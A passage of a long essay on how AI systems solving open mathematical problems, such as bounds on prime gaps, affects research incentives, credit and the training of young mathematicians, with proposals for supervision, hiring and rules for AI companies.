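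The record stayed at 246 for twelve years, but mathematicians developed several new tools in that time. Baker and Irving applied Harman's sieve to prime gaps. Stadlmann raised the limit for smooth moduli in 2023 and later made estimates for these moduli useful for finding two primes. Her 2023 paper did not improve the bound on H₁ when it appeared, but OpenAI's proof of 186 relied on it.

So the AI proof depended on ideas that people had developed while the problem was still open. But most of that work was on groups of many primes or primes in arithmetic progressions, rather than on H₁ itself. Losing one open problem does less damage when related problems lead to the same ideas, and Baker, Irving and Stadlmann would probably have done much of this work even if someone had proved the bound of 186 in 2015.

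### How an endless supply can run short

Tao argued on 8 September that fruitful open problems can run short even though mathematicians can make up as many problems as they like, just as a country surrounded by ocean can run out of drinking water. Anyone can ask for the 10^10^10th digit of π, for example, but finding it would probably teach nobody anything. A fruitful problem has some prospect of revealing connections to other questions, and is neither too easy nor hopeless with known techniques. Tao thinks people are now mining the stock of such problems "in a non-renewable fashion".

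The bound on H₁ met these conditions. The twin prime conjecture is out of reach for sieve methods because of the parity problem, while a longer run of Polymath's computation might have lowered the bound to 240 without any new idea. The question of how to make moduli above √x useful for finding just two primes fell between these in difficulty, and Stadlmann needed a new method to answer it.

OpenAI then used up most of the room for improvement that her 2023 estimate had created. Mining is a good description of this, but someone could create more room by proving an estimate for larger moduli. The reward for doing so may have shrunk, because a company could turn a new estimate into a smaller bound within days, leaving the estimate's author without credit for the record.

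Other fields lost far more open problems at once. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist who works on percolation theory, the study of how random networks connect, searched OpenAI's October release for problems he had mentioned publicly during his career. He had expected to find a few, but "Everything has been claimed to be proved", he wrote in a post that the number theorist Frank Calegari quotes at length. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) contrasts this with the Langlands program, a vast network of conjectures in number theory, and says the release made "barely a dent" in its general problems.

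Tao does not think mathematics is running out of unsolved problems. In *Math 2.0*, his slides for an October lecture, Tao (2026) notes that most problems at the current frontier remain unsolved even after massive computation, and that the frontier will always expand because problems can be arbitrarily difficult. This is compatible with his warning if what is scarce is knowledge of which problems are worth the effort. Difficulty used to be a useful clue, because a problem that several good mathematicians had failed to solve probably needed a new idea. If a model solves a problem overnight, people lose that clue, because they can't tell whether the problem needed a new idea or only a long calculation.

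### Whether the ideas come with the answer

An AI solution contaminates a problem only if it lacks ideas that people can use. The UCLA computer scientist Amit Sahai doubts that AI solutions typically lack such ideas. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026), he reports that the systems he has worked with "are already producing beautiful new ideas", and not just carrying out arguments that a strong researcher would already understand. Goldberg is more cautious in *Mathematics and AI* (2026), a statement on an Oxford web page. She expects the results in OpenAI's collection of manuscripts to be true, but considers it undecided whether any of the proofs are readable and lead to understanding.

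The prime gap case supports Sahai, because OpenAI's proof of 186 started new work. People can reuse at least two of its ideas in other proofs, splitting p³ between two conditions and partially recovering b². Kapila used methods from the paper to improve the bound for three primes. Sharifi and Astra reached 182 the day after OpenAI published, although nobody has gone below that since.

This is partly due to the type of problem. The Navier–Stokes regularity problem has a yes-or-no answer, so a solution closes it. A prime gap bound of 186 is still far from the goal of 2, so the original question remains open. Prime gaps are therefore harder to contaminate than most famous problems, and this case can't show that Tao is wrong about the others.

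Tao had given a more encouraging example in his July post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, about a result found with the AI model Fable. The conjecture is about maps given by polynomials, such as the map from (x, y) to (x + y², y). Its inverse, (x − y², y), is also given by polynomials. The Jacobian determinant measures how a map stretches volume near each point, and for this map it is always 1. The conjecture was that any polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere has a polynomial inverse.

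A counterexample to it is a map that meets the condition but sends two different points to the same place. Tao noted that the counterexample found is extremely quick to verify, and that nobody was likely to have found it by brute force. The second remark suggests that the counterexample exists for some reason that mathematicians can look for, so in this case the AI answer gave them something new to study.

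But a counterexample is unusually easy to understand because it is a short, explicit object. Proofs that are dozens of pages long take much longer, and even well-explained ones can appear faster than people can read them. Spielman writes that three problems he had thought of working on over the next few years were solved within two weeks. The people who solved them had written careful expositions, but he did not know when he would find time to read them.

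### Which problems are still safe

Tao complains that no clear line separates the problems AI can solve from those it can't, which matters to a mathematician about to spend two years on a problem. He blames this partly on how quickly the technology changes and partly on AI companies, for not disclosing their failures or how they reached their solutions. Spielman finds plenty of evidence that AI can solve problems that had defeated people for decades, but he too thinks we understand its current limits much less well.

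In early August 2026, number theorists had little reason to expect that the bound of 246 would soon be improved. It had stood for twelve years, and Polymath's computations had become so heavy that another small improvement seemed likely to take a lot more computation. Stadlmann could not have learned from public sources that a company was working on the same problem, or how far it had got.

Anyone who now tries to get the tuple down to 38 entries faces a similar problem. OpenAI may have tried this and failed, which would suggest that the next step needs a new estimate, or it may have stopped at 40 because the launch was approaching. A sentence from the company about what it tried would help researchers and take almost no effort to write. It would soon be out of date, though, because a failure by Astra is weak evidence of what its successor can do.

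### Rumours, haste and secrecy

Finally, Tao argues that if a mere rumour can prompt a huge AI effort on a problem, mathematicians with a promising idea have good reason to keep it to themselves. Liu reports that Tao fears this could reverse centuries of open science.

Antonio Auffinger, a mathematician at Northwestern University, suggests in *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians could once safely share whole proof outlines because turning an outline into a proof took so much effort that a listener could rarely finish before the speaker. Once AI does much of that work, an outline is worth far more to a competitor.

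Stadlmann's preprint had a similar effect, although it was more than an outline. Axiom Math used her method to remove four more entries within three days. The next person with a new method may decide to get every result they can from it in private before publishing.

It is less clear that a rumour attracted a crowd to prime gaps. Seven claims did appear in six days, but OpenAI had apparently started before the rumour of 22 August, and Axiom Math began from the preprint. Kintali and H. Zhang could have been responding to the rumour or the preprint, or trying out models that had recently become good enough. People also rushed to the same problem in 2013, without AI. Still, crowding may be a more general effect of the technology. Liu cites a *Nature* article from January 2026 which found that scientists who use AI publish more and receive more citations, while the range of topics they study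 narrows.

Stadlmann's reaction was the opposite of what Tao predicts. If the press accounts are right, the rumour made her publish sooner. But she left out more general results that she had already developed. Haste and secrecy are both sensible responses to the same threat, since a researcher can protect a claim to a result by publishing it and still protect the method by keeping it secret.

Auffinger has seen both. Within a few weeks, colleagues told him that they would stop posting on arXiv, and trainees rushed papers online for fear that someone else would carry out strategies already outlined in earlier work. He now advises his students to be more careful about sharing unfinished work. This is one person's experience, and people who say they'll stop posting may change their minds, but it is direct evidence that Tao's prediction has started to come true.

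Secrecy in mathematics is not new. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, telling almost nobody, before he announced a proof in 1993. And some mathematicians have responded to AI by sharing more. Colbrook (2026), in *AIM*, invites people to work together on a new public list of open problems in applied mathematics, with precise statements, motivation and references. Colbrook hopes that students and early-career researchers especially will use it. The list is welcome, but it contains problems that its organisers are willing to share, and Tao is worried about the ones people keep to themselves.

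Auffinger thinks a community can deliberately change such incentives, and cites genetics as an example. Scientists on the Human Genome Project adopted the Bermuda Principles, which called for DNA sequences to be made public quickly. The later Fort Lauderdale Agreement was also meant to ensure proper recognition for those who produced the data, and it set out responsibilities for producers, users and funding agencies. Auffinger does not claim to know what the mathematical equivalent would be. For prime gaps, it might have meant giving Stadlmann some time to improve her own bound before others did, although nobody could have forced a company to wait.

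### Calegari's reply

Many mathematicians are less worried than Tao. Jeremy Avigad, a logician at Carnegie Mellon University, has followed the discussion on Tao's blog and on Proofs and Prompts. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) calls the discussion's tone "generally positive and encouraging", even though everyone expects their daily work to change.

Calegari, who teaches at the University of Chicago, makes the fullest case for not being sad. He agrees with some of the complaints and calls OpenAI's October papers "atrociously written", despite "some tremendous ideas". But he thinks a field does not end when someone solves its central problems, which only mark the most natural boundaries of what people currently understand. He argues that even solving every problem in the Langlands program would not have "solved number theory", any more than the periodic table solved chemistry.

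His historical example is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetry. Daniel Gorenstein set out a plan for it in 1972 and announced its completion in 1983, although other mathematicians needed another two decades to finish one of the cases. Interest in the subject then cooled because the famous problem had been solved. Good questions remained, such as why the Monster, the largest of the exceptional groups, exists. Calegari concludes that after an AI solves a problem, mathematicians should explore the paths it skipped instead of declaring the subject finished, and that universities should reward this work when they hire.

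The example also supports Tao's argument. People wrote the classification themselves, collaborating closely over many years. If interest faded even then, it could fade faster after a badly written AI proof that nobody feels attached to. Calegari's answer depends on universities changing what they reward, which may not happen quickly.

His other example is the number ζ(3), the sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 + …, which is about 1.202. Roger Apéry proved in the 1970s that it is irrational. His proof has inspired Calegari for more than 30 years because it hints at a hidden connection between two areas of mathematics, not because of its conclusion. Calegari hopes AI will free mathematicians from being stuck on the first natural conjecture they can't prove, so that they can pursue deeper questions of this kind. But a proof of the same fact by brute calculation would have given him nothing to pursue.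 So, as Tao says, whether a solved problem opens new ones depends on how it is solved.

People still play chess even though computers beat them, which is another reason for hope. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go, and quote Buckmaster's description of the Navier–Stokes episode as "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". The comparison is more comforting for mathematicians who enjoy understanding a proof than for those who need to be first, because a theorem can be new only once, while chess players can always start another game.

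### A contest for insights

On 5 September Tao (2026) suggested that AI companies compete to be the first to announce a new insight instead of a solution. He described this in a single sentence, without rules or judges, so he may have meant it more as a criticism than a plan.

The results on prime gaps would rank differently in such a contest. OpenAI proved the best bound, followed by Axiom Math and then Stadlmann. Judged on new ideas, Stadlmann would be ahead of Axiom Math, which mostly found better parameters for her method. OpenAI would still do well, but it would have had to announce an idea instead of a number. It might have said that a large prime factor does no harm if there are enough small ones alongside it, and that a sieve can divide this requirement between its two lists of divisors, which other number theorists could have started using at once.

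A contest for insights would be hard to judge. Tao explains in his slides that companies concentrated on solving problems partly because anyone can verify a proof objectively, even by computer, while mathematicians disagree about which mathematics is interesting. He also describes AI as much weaker at subjective tasks. In a contest for insights, companies would have to give up a score that everyone accepts and compete where their models are less impressive. Six days later, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists signed a declaration objecting to the use of mathematical problems as a benchmark, but insights are hard to turn into a benchmark.

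Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown, offers a more definite proposal in *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026). He starts from the idea that proofs were always a proxy for human understanding and asks what else could serve as one. He wants mathematicians to agree on what counts as a "motivated explanation", and to give new and compelling ones the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have traditionally earned. This would give people a reason to return to a problem after an AI system had solved it.

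Explanations can become a poor proxy too, since a language model can easily produce one that sounds insightful but isn't. A better test is whether other people can do something new with the idea. Stadlmann's method passes this test because Axiom Math used it, and OpenAI's passes because Kapila used it. This evidence takes at least days, and often years, to appear, so a company can't announce it on the day it launches a model.

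## Problems on which young mathematicians learn

An apprenticeship problem is an open problem of moderate difficulty that a student or young researcher works on to learn how to do research. A supervisor usually chooses the first one. It has to be unsolved, because a doctorate requires original work, but the student should be able to solve it within a year or so by making one or two changes to known methods.

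Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). One respondent described starting this way. An older student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations for a more general case of an earlier paper. Doing them gave the respondent a first paper and a mentor for the rest of the doctorate. The respondent added that the same task would not be hard for AI.

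A beginner learns technique by making a method work in a case that no textbook covers. The work also trains judgement. Koberda's examples, in *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026), are telling a technical obstacle from a conceptual one and a natural generalisation from an artificial one. Publishing the solution then helps the beginner get a job. Koberda explains that a strong thesis used to give employers fairly reliable evidence of skill, persistence and some independence.

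### Why a known bound makes a good first problem

Someone trying to improve a known bound starts with a working method and a number to beat. Even partial progress is a theorem, such as reducing a prime gap tuple from 50 entries to 48 when the goal was 45.

Mathematicians made many small improvements during the Polymath years, beginning with Trudgian's better tuple for Zhang's theorem. People who understood only one part of the argument could try to improve that part. But the work was open to experts as well as beginners. Established mathematicians like Tao made many of the improvements, and most of the easy ones had been made within months.

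Stadlmann's own progress was slower. Her 2023 estimate for smooth moduli did not improve the bound on H₁, and Lewulis has since superseded her bound for three primes from the same year. But to prove the estimate, she had to learn the Zhang-type estimates and Harman's sieve in detail. Three years later she used that knowledge to relax those estimates and prove H₁ ≤ 240.

Stadlmann's paper on the bound of 240 left a good problem for a student to learn from. She had explained how a computer could search for better limits on large factors and how to divide the region into several bands. A student could have spent a year using those suggestions to find a shorter tuple, and would have learned the whole method by doing so. Axiom Math's team shortened the tuple from 49 entries to 45 in three days.

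### Why AI reaches these problems early

Liu reports Tao's explanation that supervisors normally start graduate students on moderately difficult projects rather than the hardest open problems. These projects bring research experience and some professional recognition, and Tao says they are now within AI's reach. In 2024 he compared the early reasoning model o1 to a mediocre but not completely incompetent graduate student, so models came close to a beginner's level well before they could settle famous conjectures. Tao says that replacing graduate students with AI may still produce papers of graduate-student quality, but it won't train the next generation of students.

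Students can no longer avoid being overtaken by choosing a harder problem. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Claude needed about six weeks for the proof that settled the Riemann hypothesis. One respondent to the survey felt that working on any publicly known conjecture was risky, and had already been deterred from at least two projects. Another wrote that one can no longer publish partial results, because someone may quickly solve the full problem. A third thought that papers can no longer mention open problems or future directions. Students often find their first problem in those passages, so leaving them out would hurt even people who have never had a result overtaken.

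Young mathematicians can lose their training, the credit for their work, or their reason to enter the field. These losses have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with the others.

A student can still learn a lot from a problem that a model solved last week. Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, points out that nobody seriously proposed to stop teaching integration when computers became able to do it, and criticises supervisors who tell students to give up the old ways of studying. But a solved problem is a different exercise, because the student no longer has to decide whether the statement is true or when to give up, and may be tempted to read the answer. Koberda uses the term "premature offloading" for giving a machine a task that would have taught the student a necessary skill. One respondent described asking AI to explain arguments in papers, and finding it harder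 each time to work through one alone.

Credit is easier to lose, because it goes to whoever publishes first, however much the student has learned. Scientific American wrote that any one of three AI results, including the Jacobian counterexample, would have been enough a few months earlier to get a young mathematician a tenure-track job. Koberda adds that readers can no longer tell from a finished theorem who did the thinking. This devalues the work of students who never use AI, since they can't easily prove it.

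Whether people want to enter mathematics depends on what they expect, including whether there will be jobs, so someone can stop wanting to enter the field without having worked on any problems.

### Which losses the prime gap episode shows

Stadlmann lost some credit. Her record lasted three days, and she published before she had worked out the better bounds that her more general results seemed likely to give. But Axiom Math and Tao both credited her with the method, and she already had a research post at Illinois. A doctoral student with the same theorem and no other papers would have had more to lose.

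Stadlmann had finished her work, so she still got the training it provided. If anyone lost training, it was a hypothetical student who would have spent a year getting from 49 entries to 45. Such a student may never have existed, since experts took the easy steps in 2013 too. The episode also created new problems of a suitable size for young mathematicians. Kapila adapted OpenAI's methods to three primes, and a similar project for four or five primes might suit a beginner, unless someone gives it to a model first.

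The episode itself provides no evidence that people lost the motive to become mathematicians. Brandenberger and colleagues list four AI results that prompted them to write about the subject, including the Navier–Stokes solution but not the prime gap bounds.

### Evidence from other young researchers

Tao has said that junior researchers lost projects in October. In an interview published on 15 October, he said that OpenAI's release of several hundred results had disrupted some of their work, and that mathematicians with overlapping projects had received no warning (EconoTimes, *Terence Tao Says OpenAI Math Release Disrupted Junior Researchers' Work*, 2026). Bumiller (2026), in *Why One of the World’s Greatest Mathematicians Is on a ‘War Footing’*, similarly reports that some mathematicians were close to solving problems they had worked on for years. Tao told her that AI threatens senior academics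 like himself less than people who are starting out. He is well placed to hear about such cases, but neither article gives a number.

Of the 266 survey respondents who answered the question, 69.9% said that over the last couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. DeepTech reports that more than three quarters felt less motivated to do research, and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3% expected more difficulty getting an academic post.

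The organisers call the questionnaire an informal temperature check. They spread it through email lists and group chats, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. The question about staying in mathematics asked whether the probability had gone up or down, but not by how much, so a student who went from 90% to 85% counts the same in the 69.9% as one who has decided to leave. On the other hand, almost everyone answered before OpenAI's October release, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came later still, so the mood may have worsened since.

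The survey also found that many young mathematicians use AI reluctantly. According to DeepTech, more than half of those who use it for research don't enjoy it, and about 17% of all respondents spend $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. Among respondents who pay for a subscription or get one through work, 62% pay at least partly themselves. Some respondents fear that the job market will favour people who can afford the best models. Students would then lose credit even if nobody had solved their problems.

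Tristan Buckmaster (2026), whose own work was involved in the Navier–Stokes dispute, argues in *Mathematics is a subject for the young* that senior mathematicians have a duty to protect students' unpublished ideas and to recognise the students who had them. He accuses AI companies of mining unpublished work, private notes and grant applications while competing against their own customers with models that the public can't use. On this view, a student who discusses an unfinished proof with a chatbot may be helping a competitor.

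Buckmaster isn't a neutral source, since he had complained about OpenAI's conduct a few weeks earlier and had worked with an Anthropic employee. The conflict of interest he describes is real, whether or not a company has ever used a student's idea in this way. The bound of 186 is not an example of such use, because OpenAI's proof uses none of the methods new in Stadlmann's unpublished paper. Still, fear of it alone changes how people behave. One survey respondent used to love sharing ongoing work and is now afraid to.

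Falling PhD admissions are weak evidence about the effects of AI, because funding cuts can also reduce admissions, even if just as many students apply. On 21 July, six weeks before the prime gap announcements, Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that PhD admissions at top research universities were down 15% for the autumn, the second decline in a row, and that George Washington University's mathematics doctorate would admit no funded students. She named no source for the 15% and didn't say whether it covered mathematics alone. She also reported that federal funding for mathematics research had fallen by roughly 72% because of cuts to the National Science Foundation.

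Applications would measure motive better than admissions, but the first people to apply after September's events were still preparing their applications in October. The blog Proofs and Prompts ran a week of posts for them. In one, an anonymous PhD student asked who would become the new mathematicians. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut replied on the blog in *A Response to “Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?”* (2026), urging tenured colleagues to read the student's post because many students think the same way.

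Koberda writes that Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, stopped taking graduate students because a conventional project might prepare them for a career that no longer exists. In *The Math Superstar Who’s Terrified of AI*, Cohen (2026) makes the narrower claim that Tsimerman stopped taking students who weren't engaging with AI. If Cohen is right, Tsimerman was still willing to train students, but only for a different kind of mathematics.

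### The case for larger projects

Sinisa Slijepcevic, a professor at the University of Zagreb who also runs a company, sees an opportunity in these developments. *Letter to young mathematicians* (Slijepcevic, 2026) argues that mathematical culture has rewarded incremental questions for too long. Experts became very good at choosing problems solvable in a reasonable time, which is the skill a supervisor needs to find an apprenticeship problem. Slijepcevic now wants them to aim much higher. If an ordinary AI model can prove a statement from a single prompt, perhaps that statement should count only as a lemma.

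Slijepcevic's example is the Navier–Stokes equations. OpenAI's solution concerns a fluid driven by an external force, and leaves open whether a flow without such a force always stays smooth. He thinks the important question is how these flows behave in general. Even in two dimensions, mathematicians can't fully describe how vortices merge, and they lack the language and conjectures to ask about it properly. A young mathematician could start by developing both.

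The comparable step for prime gaps would be to look for new information about primes instead of a better region for the same estimates. That probably suits a postdoc better than a first-year student. If a student spends two years on a bound without improving it, a supervisor who knows the method can usually see why. When nobody can yet formulate the question, it's hard to tell whether a student is making slow progress or is lost, and doctoral funding is limited.

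AI may make such projects less daunting. One survey respondent now gets stuck less often and feels braver about unsolved problems, because AI always suggests something to start from. But this respondent has also missed a few obvious observations that AI didn't suggest. Another spends less time on details and more on the big picture, and expects AI to be better at the big picture too within a year or two.

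András Juhász makes a related argument in his essay for Proofs and Prompts. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but sees no reason to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to put problems off limits to AI, but it leaves open how beginners will acquire that ability if the usual way was to solve such problems.

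Posing problems is one candidate. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) would rather mathematicians asked what they want to happen to mathematics, because asking what will happen turns them into spectators. In July Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Roytburg that machines were "abysmal" at asking questions. But in the same article he thought AI couldn't yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, and four months later Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. *Hostages* (2026) also expects AI to pose essentially new problems eventually.

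Koberda's argument is safer because it doesn't assume limits on what AI can do. He thinks a society needs people who can judge machine output and overrule it, so students should learn to ask questions and check proofs even if a model does both better.

### Proposals for supervision

Koberda proposes dividing a doctorate between two modes of work. In "independent mode", students work without AI whenever the aim is to develop or test a skill that AI could otherwise supply. In "augmented mode", they may use AI in their research, perhaps even aggressively, but should do so carefully and intelligently. He describes a similar proposal by David Glickenstein, who would keep AI out of most timed qualifying examinations but set other tasks in which students check and correct machine-assisted work. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a dialogue about the future of mathematics departments, places some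 of the responsibility on supervisors. It argues that students should set aside time to work alone and that departments should make sure they can.

Such rules would mostly repair training. They would work even if AI had solved every problem a supervisor could think of, since a student in independent mode can rediscover a known proof. The respondent whose career began with tedious calculations wants supervisors to keep giving students small projects, even ones ChatGPT could do. But a student who works this way will publish less than one who doesn't, and one respondent who avoids AI already sees others with more papers. Unless universities change how they hire, careful training could become a disadvantage.

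### Proposals for assessment and hiring

Koberda would also give the thesis defence more weight. Examiners could change a hypothesis and ask what goes wrong, or have the student reconstruct part of the argument. For a thesis on Stadlmann's method, they might ask why the limit for three large coordinates can't be much higher than the limit for two. The thesis would describe failed approaches and list the tasks the author gave to a machine.

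Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, apply the same idea to hiring. They want universities to judge people by their talks, discussion, oral examinations, mentoring and joint work, and not by papers alone. A student whose theorem a company had published first would then regain some credit by showing how well they understood it. According to Liu, Tao already relies more on projects and oral assessment in his teaching, and wants students to learn to verify AI output independently.

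A hiring committee can count the papers of several hundred applicants, but it can't have a long mathematical conversation with each of them, so it would probably still use papers to draw up the shortlist. Conversation also has its own biases. Koberda warns that oral examinations can favour certain personalities and native speakers, and that criteria like "taste" could increase the power of famous professors and their favourites. He therefore wants several kinds of evidence, and assessors from more than one institution.

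Other proposals would protect credit by keeping ideas private until their authors are ready to share them. Slijepcevic recommends using AI systems in controlled environments, where nobody can see unpublished work or train a model on it. *Hostages* suggests that mathematics departments install their own language models, independent of commercial ones. This would address Buckmaster's complaint about private notes, but it wouldn't have helped Stadlmann, since a company can work on the same problem without seeing anyone's notes.

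### Credit for explanations

According to Alonso (2026), in *Review of «Mathematics is a subject for the young»*, Buckmaster also wants credit to depend on good exposition, collaboration and new methods, and no longer on speed or journal prestige. Stadlmann would do well under such a system because others have already used her method.

Sanderson has worked out the part about exposition in more detail. His "motivated explanation" explains how anyone would think of an idea. A proof often begins with definitions, but a motivated explanation must show the reader a problem before introducing the construction that solves it. It can start with a natural idea that turns out to be wrong, and it should explain why the theorem is the right one to ask for. The test is whether each new idea has a clear origin. Sanderson admits that this test will never be as definite as checking a proof in Lean, but thinks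 it is definite enough to be practical.

A self-contained explanation of Stadlmann's region would be a good project for a student. Her paper contains all the ingredients, but readers still need to consult the older proofs. The explanation might begin with two natural ideas that fail: enlarging Polymath's region and forbidding all large divisors. The reader would then arrive at her limits by asking which large divisors the estimates can handle. A self-contained account of the appendix to OpenAI's paper would also be a good student project.

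Sanderson's proposal could repair both training and credit, as long as students write the explanations themselves. They would have to understand a difficult proof well enough to rebuild it, and they would have something to publish. Explaining a proof would not teach everything that working on an open problem does, because the student knows from the start that the method works. Examiners would also need to question students, since a language model can write a fluent explanation too.

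Universities would have to value this work much more than they do now. Sanderson quotes Timothy Gowers, who spent about half his working time for five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a large collection of expository articles. Gowers doubted that anyone would have offered him the job if he hadn't won a Fields Medal. Some young mathematicians are sceptical for the same reason. One respondent to the survey thinks the people who promote this work mostly have tenure already, and finds it hard to imagine anyone paying for it on a large scale. Another felt insulted at being turned from a collaborator into a "machine checker" when professors handed over AI-generated proofs to check.

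### Whether people will still want to enter

None of these proposals would give people much reason to enter mathematics if there were no jobs. One respondent compared $2,000 of AI use with a postdoc's $40,000 a year and didn't trust administrators to choose the postdoc. Etingof and Gerovitch are more hopeful. They expect universities to keep needing human teachers, and note that donors have endowed many positions specifically for mathematics, so universities generally can't spend the money on anything else. These are good reasons to think the profession won't vanish soon, but teaching needs and endowments do more to preserve existing posts than to create new ones.

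Clear hiring rules would help with the part of the problem that mathematicians control. Several respondents were less worried about AI itself than about not knowing how they would be judged in a few years. One said that mathematicians need to design a way to coexist with AI, and was waiting to see whether this would happen before choosing a career: "if it doesn't, I'll leave."

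## Rules proposed for companies that work on open problems

On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The declaration, which Tao posted on his blog, describes what they think has gone wrong but mostly leaves open how to fix it. Two other groups proposed detailed rules. One had published its recommendations in June, and the other formed after the declaration appeared.

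### What the Fields medallists object to

The signatories say a proof used to become useful through years of effort by other mathematicians, who gave talks about it, simplified it and connected it to other work, ideally until students could learn it from a textbook. In their view, famous problems made good targets because solving one was "a certain sign of new insights", but the solution was only a proxy for understanding.

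The medallists think AI companies pursue the proxy for its own sake, as a benchmark for their models. The "misalignment" in the title is between these companies and mathematicians, who want different things. AI researchers usually apply the word to a system whose goals differ from those its developers intended.

The medallists also object to rushed announcements, which leave no time to write up a proof properly, isolate its new methods or cite earlier work. Missing citations raise questions of plagiarism. An AI system's ideas will never become part of the subject unless mathematicians are willing to develop them.

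The declaration's signatories ask only, in very general terms, that mathematicians, the companies and society as a whole address these issues urgently. They say mathematicians will have to adapt "in several ways" but don't list any, and they give companies no instructions about dates, citations or failed attempts. They also don't ask anyone to stop using AI, which they think could speed up genuine understanding. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, reports that nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the declaration by 22 September.

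### Prime gaps or Navier–Stokes

The declaration mentions neither prime gaps nor the Navier–Stokes equations. Tao writes in his introduction that it grew out of discussions among the signatories "over the last week". Taken literally, this puts the start of the discussions around 4 September, the day after the prime gap announcements and four days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution. Tao had complained publicly on 3 September, so the prime gap episode probably helped to start the discussions.

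The signatories probably acted quickly because of the Navier–Stokes announcement, and Tao regrets that they had no time to consult more widely. This second announcement was a much bigger event than the first. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a solution, and the dispute over credit was uglier. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had offered him sole authorship of a paper acknowledging that its model had solved the problem. He also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wanted to exclude Buckmaster's collaborator Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. Buckmaster said that when he threatened to tell the press, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" OpenAI did not immediately respond to the magazine's request for comment.

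The wording also fits Navier–Stokes better, because a complaint about rushed announcements without a proper write-up applies only partly to OpenAI's 39-page paper on 186. But the medallists write about several months of AI results, so neither event can be the whole explanation.

### The earlier declaration from Leiden

Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* on 2 June. It came out of a conference of about 60 people at Leiden University in September 2025. A working group of 16 then spent eight months on the text and asked other mathematicians for comments. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 4,400 people have signed it. Tao says his group had no time to follow this slower process.

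Most of the Leiden recommendations are for mathematicians. They should disclose the tools they use, search for the sources of an idea that a model gives them, and say so openly if they can't find any. They remain responsible for the correctness of what they publish. Professional organisations should insist on peer-reviewed publication and prepare to step in when someone claims a major result by unconventional means. Governments should consult experts instead of relying on press releases, and should pay for public computing facilities.

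The working group asks less of companies. It says that collaborations between mathematicians and industry should meet the standards mathematicians expect of their colleagues, and that employees should be free to speak openly about company policies. The group admits that mathematicians have a recognised voice in public policy but "no comparable role" in corporate decisions.

The group warned against publicising results on "market timelines" and using mathematical tasks to advertise a product's general reasoning. Those warnings apply rather well to 3 September, three months later, when OpenAI announced 186 in the post that launched Astra.

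The group also wants credit and responsibility to stay with humans. OpenAI openly broke that rule when it credited the proof of 186 to Astra. But if Astra did find the proof, crediting a person with it would be misleading. It would be more useful to require a named person to answer for the paper, whoever or whatever found the proof.

### An advisory group writes the detailed rules

OpenAI responded to the medallists on 21 September in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The company reported that an internal model, in training since 28 August, had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems besides Navier–Stokes. OpenAI said it would take advice on how to publish the results.

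The advice came from AGMAI, a group of nine mathematicians and physicists at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its members include Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Martin Hairer, one of the medallists who signed the declaration. OpenAI had approached some of them about forming an external advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead. Hairer says they are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from the usual confidentiality. He also admits that companies can ignore them. He joined partly because he felt mathematicians could hardly complain about OpenAI's conduct if they refused to explain how to do better.

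AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) followed on 29 September, after more than 600 mathematicians had sent in their views. The group first asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders can't use. The remaining recommendations are for companies that do it anyway. A mathematician who fully understands a proof should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. If nobody understands the proof yet, the company has to do much more, including paying for the work of understanding it. Independent non-profit institutions would distribute the money, so that the company can't direct the research.

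The two companies' prime gap papers would probably fall under different parts of these rules. Axiom Math's has nine human authors, including experts in the field, so AGMAI would ask only for the usual steps, even though its result also overtook Stadlmann's. OpenAI's paper names no human author who takes responsibility for the proof.

### Five rules applied to August

AGMAI's list, Tao's complaints and the two declarations suggest five rules for companies: disclose results promptly, report failures, credit sources, write readably, and consult people known to be working on the problem. Prompt disclosure and consultation could have changed what happened between 22 August and 3 September. The other three rules mostly concern what a company publishes, and OpenAI published nothing about the bound until 3 September.

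#### Disclosing promptly

If OpenAI already had a bound below 240 on 22 August and had announced it that day, Stadlmann would never have held the record. But she would have had no reason to hurry, and could have finished her more general results and tidied her code before posting. Kintali, H. Zhang, and Song and Yue might have chosen other targets.

OpenAI would have lost a headline for its launch and had less time to find mistakes. It could have limited the risk from undetected mistakes by announcing the bound as provisional.

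Outsiders would rarely notice a breach, because only the company knows when its model found a proof. AGMAI wants companies to deposit their results in repositories they don't control. This would show when a paper became public, but not how long the company had held it. Employees know that, so the Leiden group's demand that they be free to speak might do more to enforce this rule.

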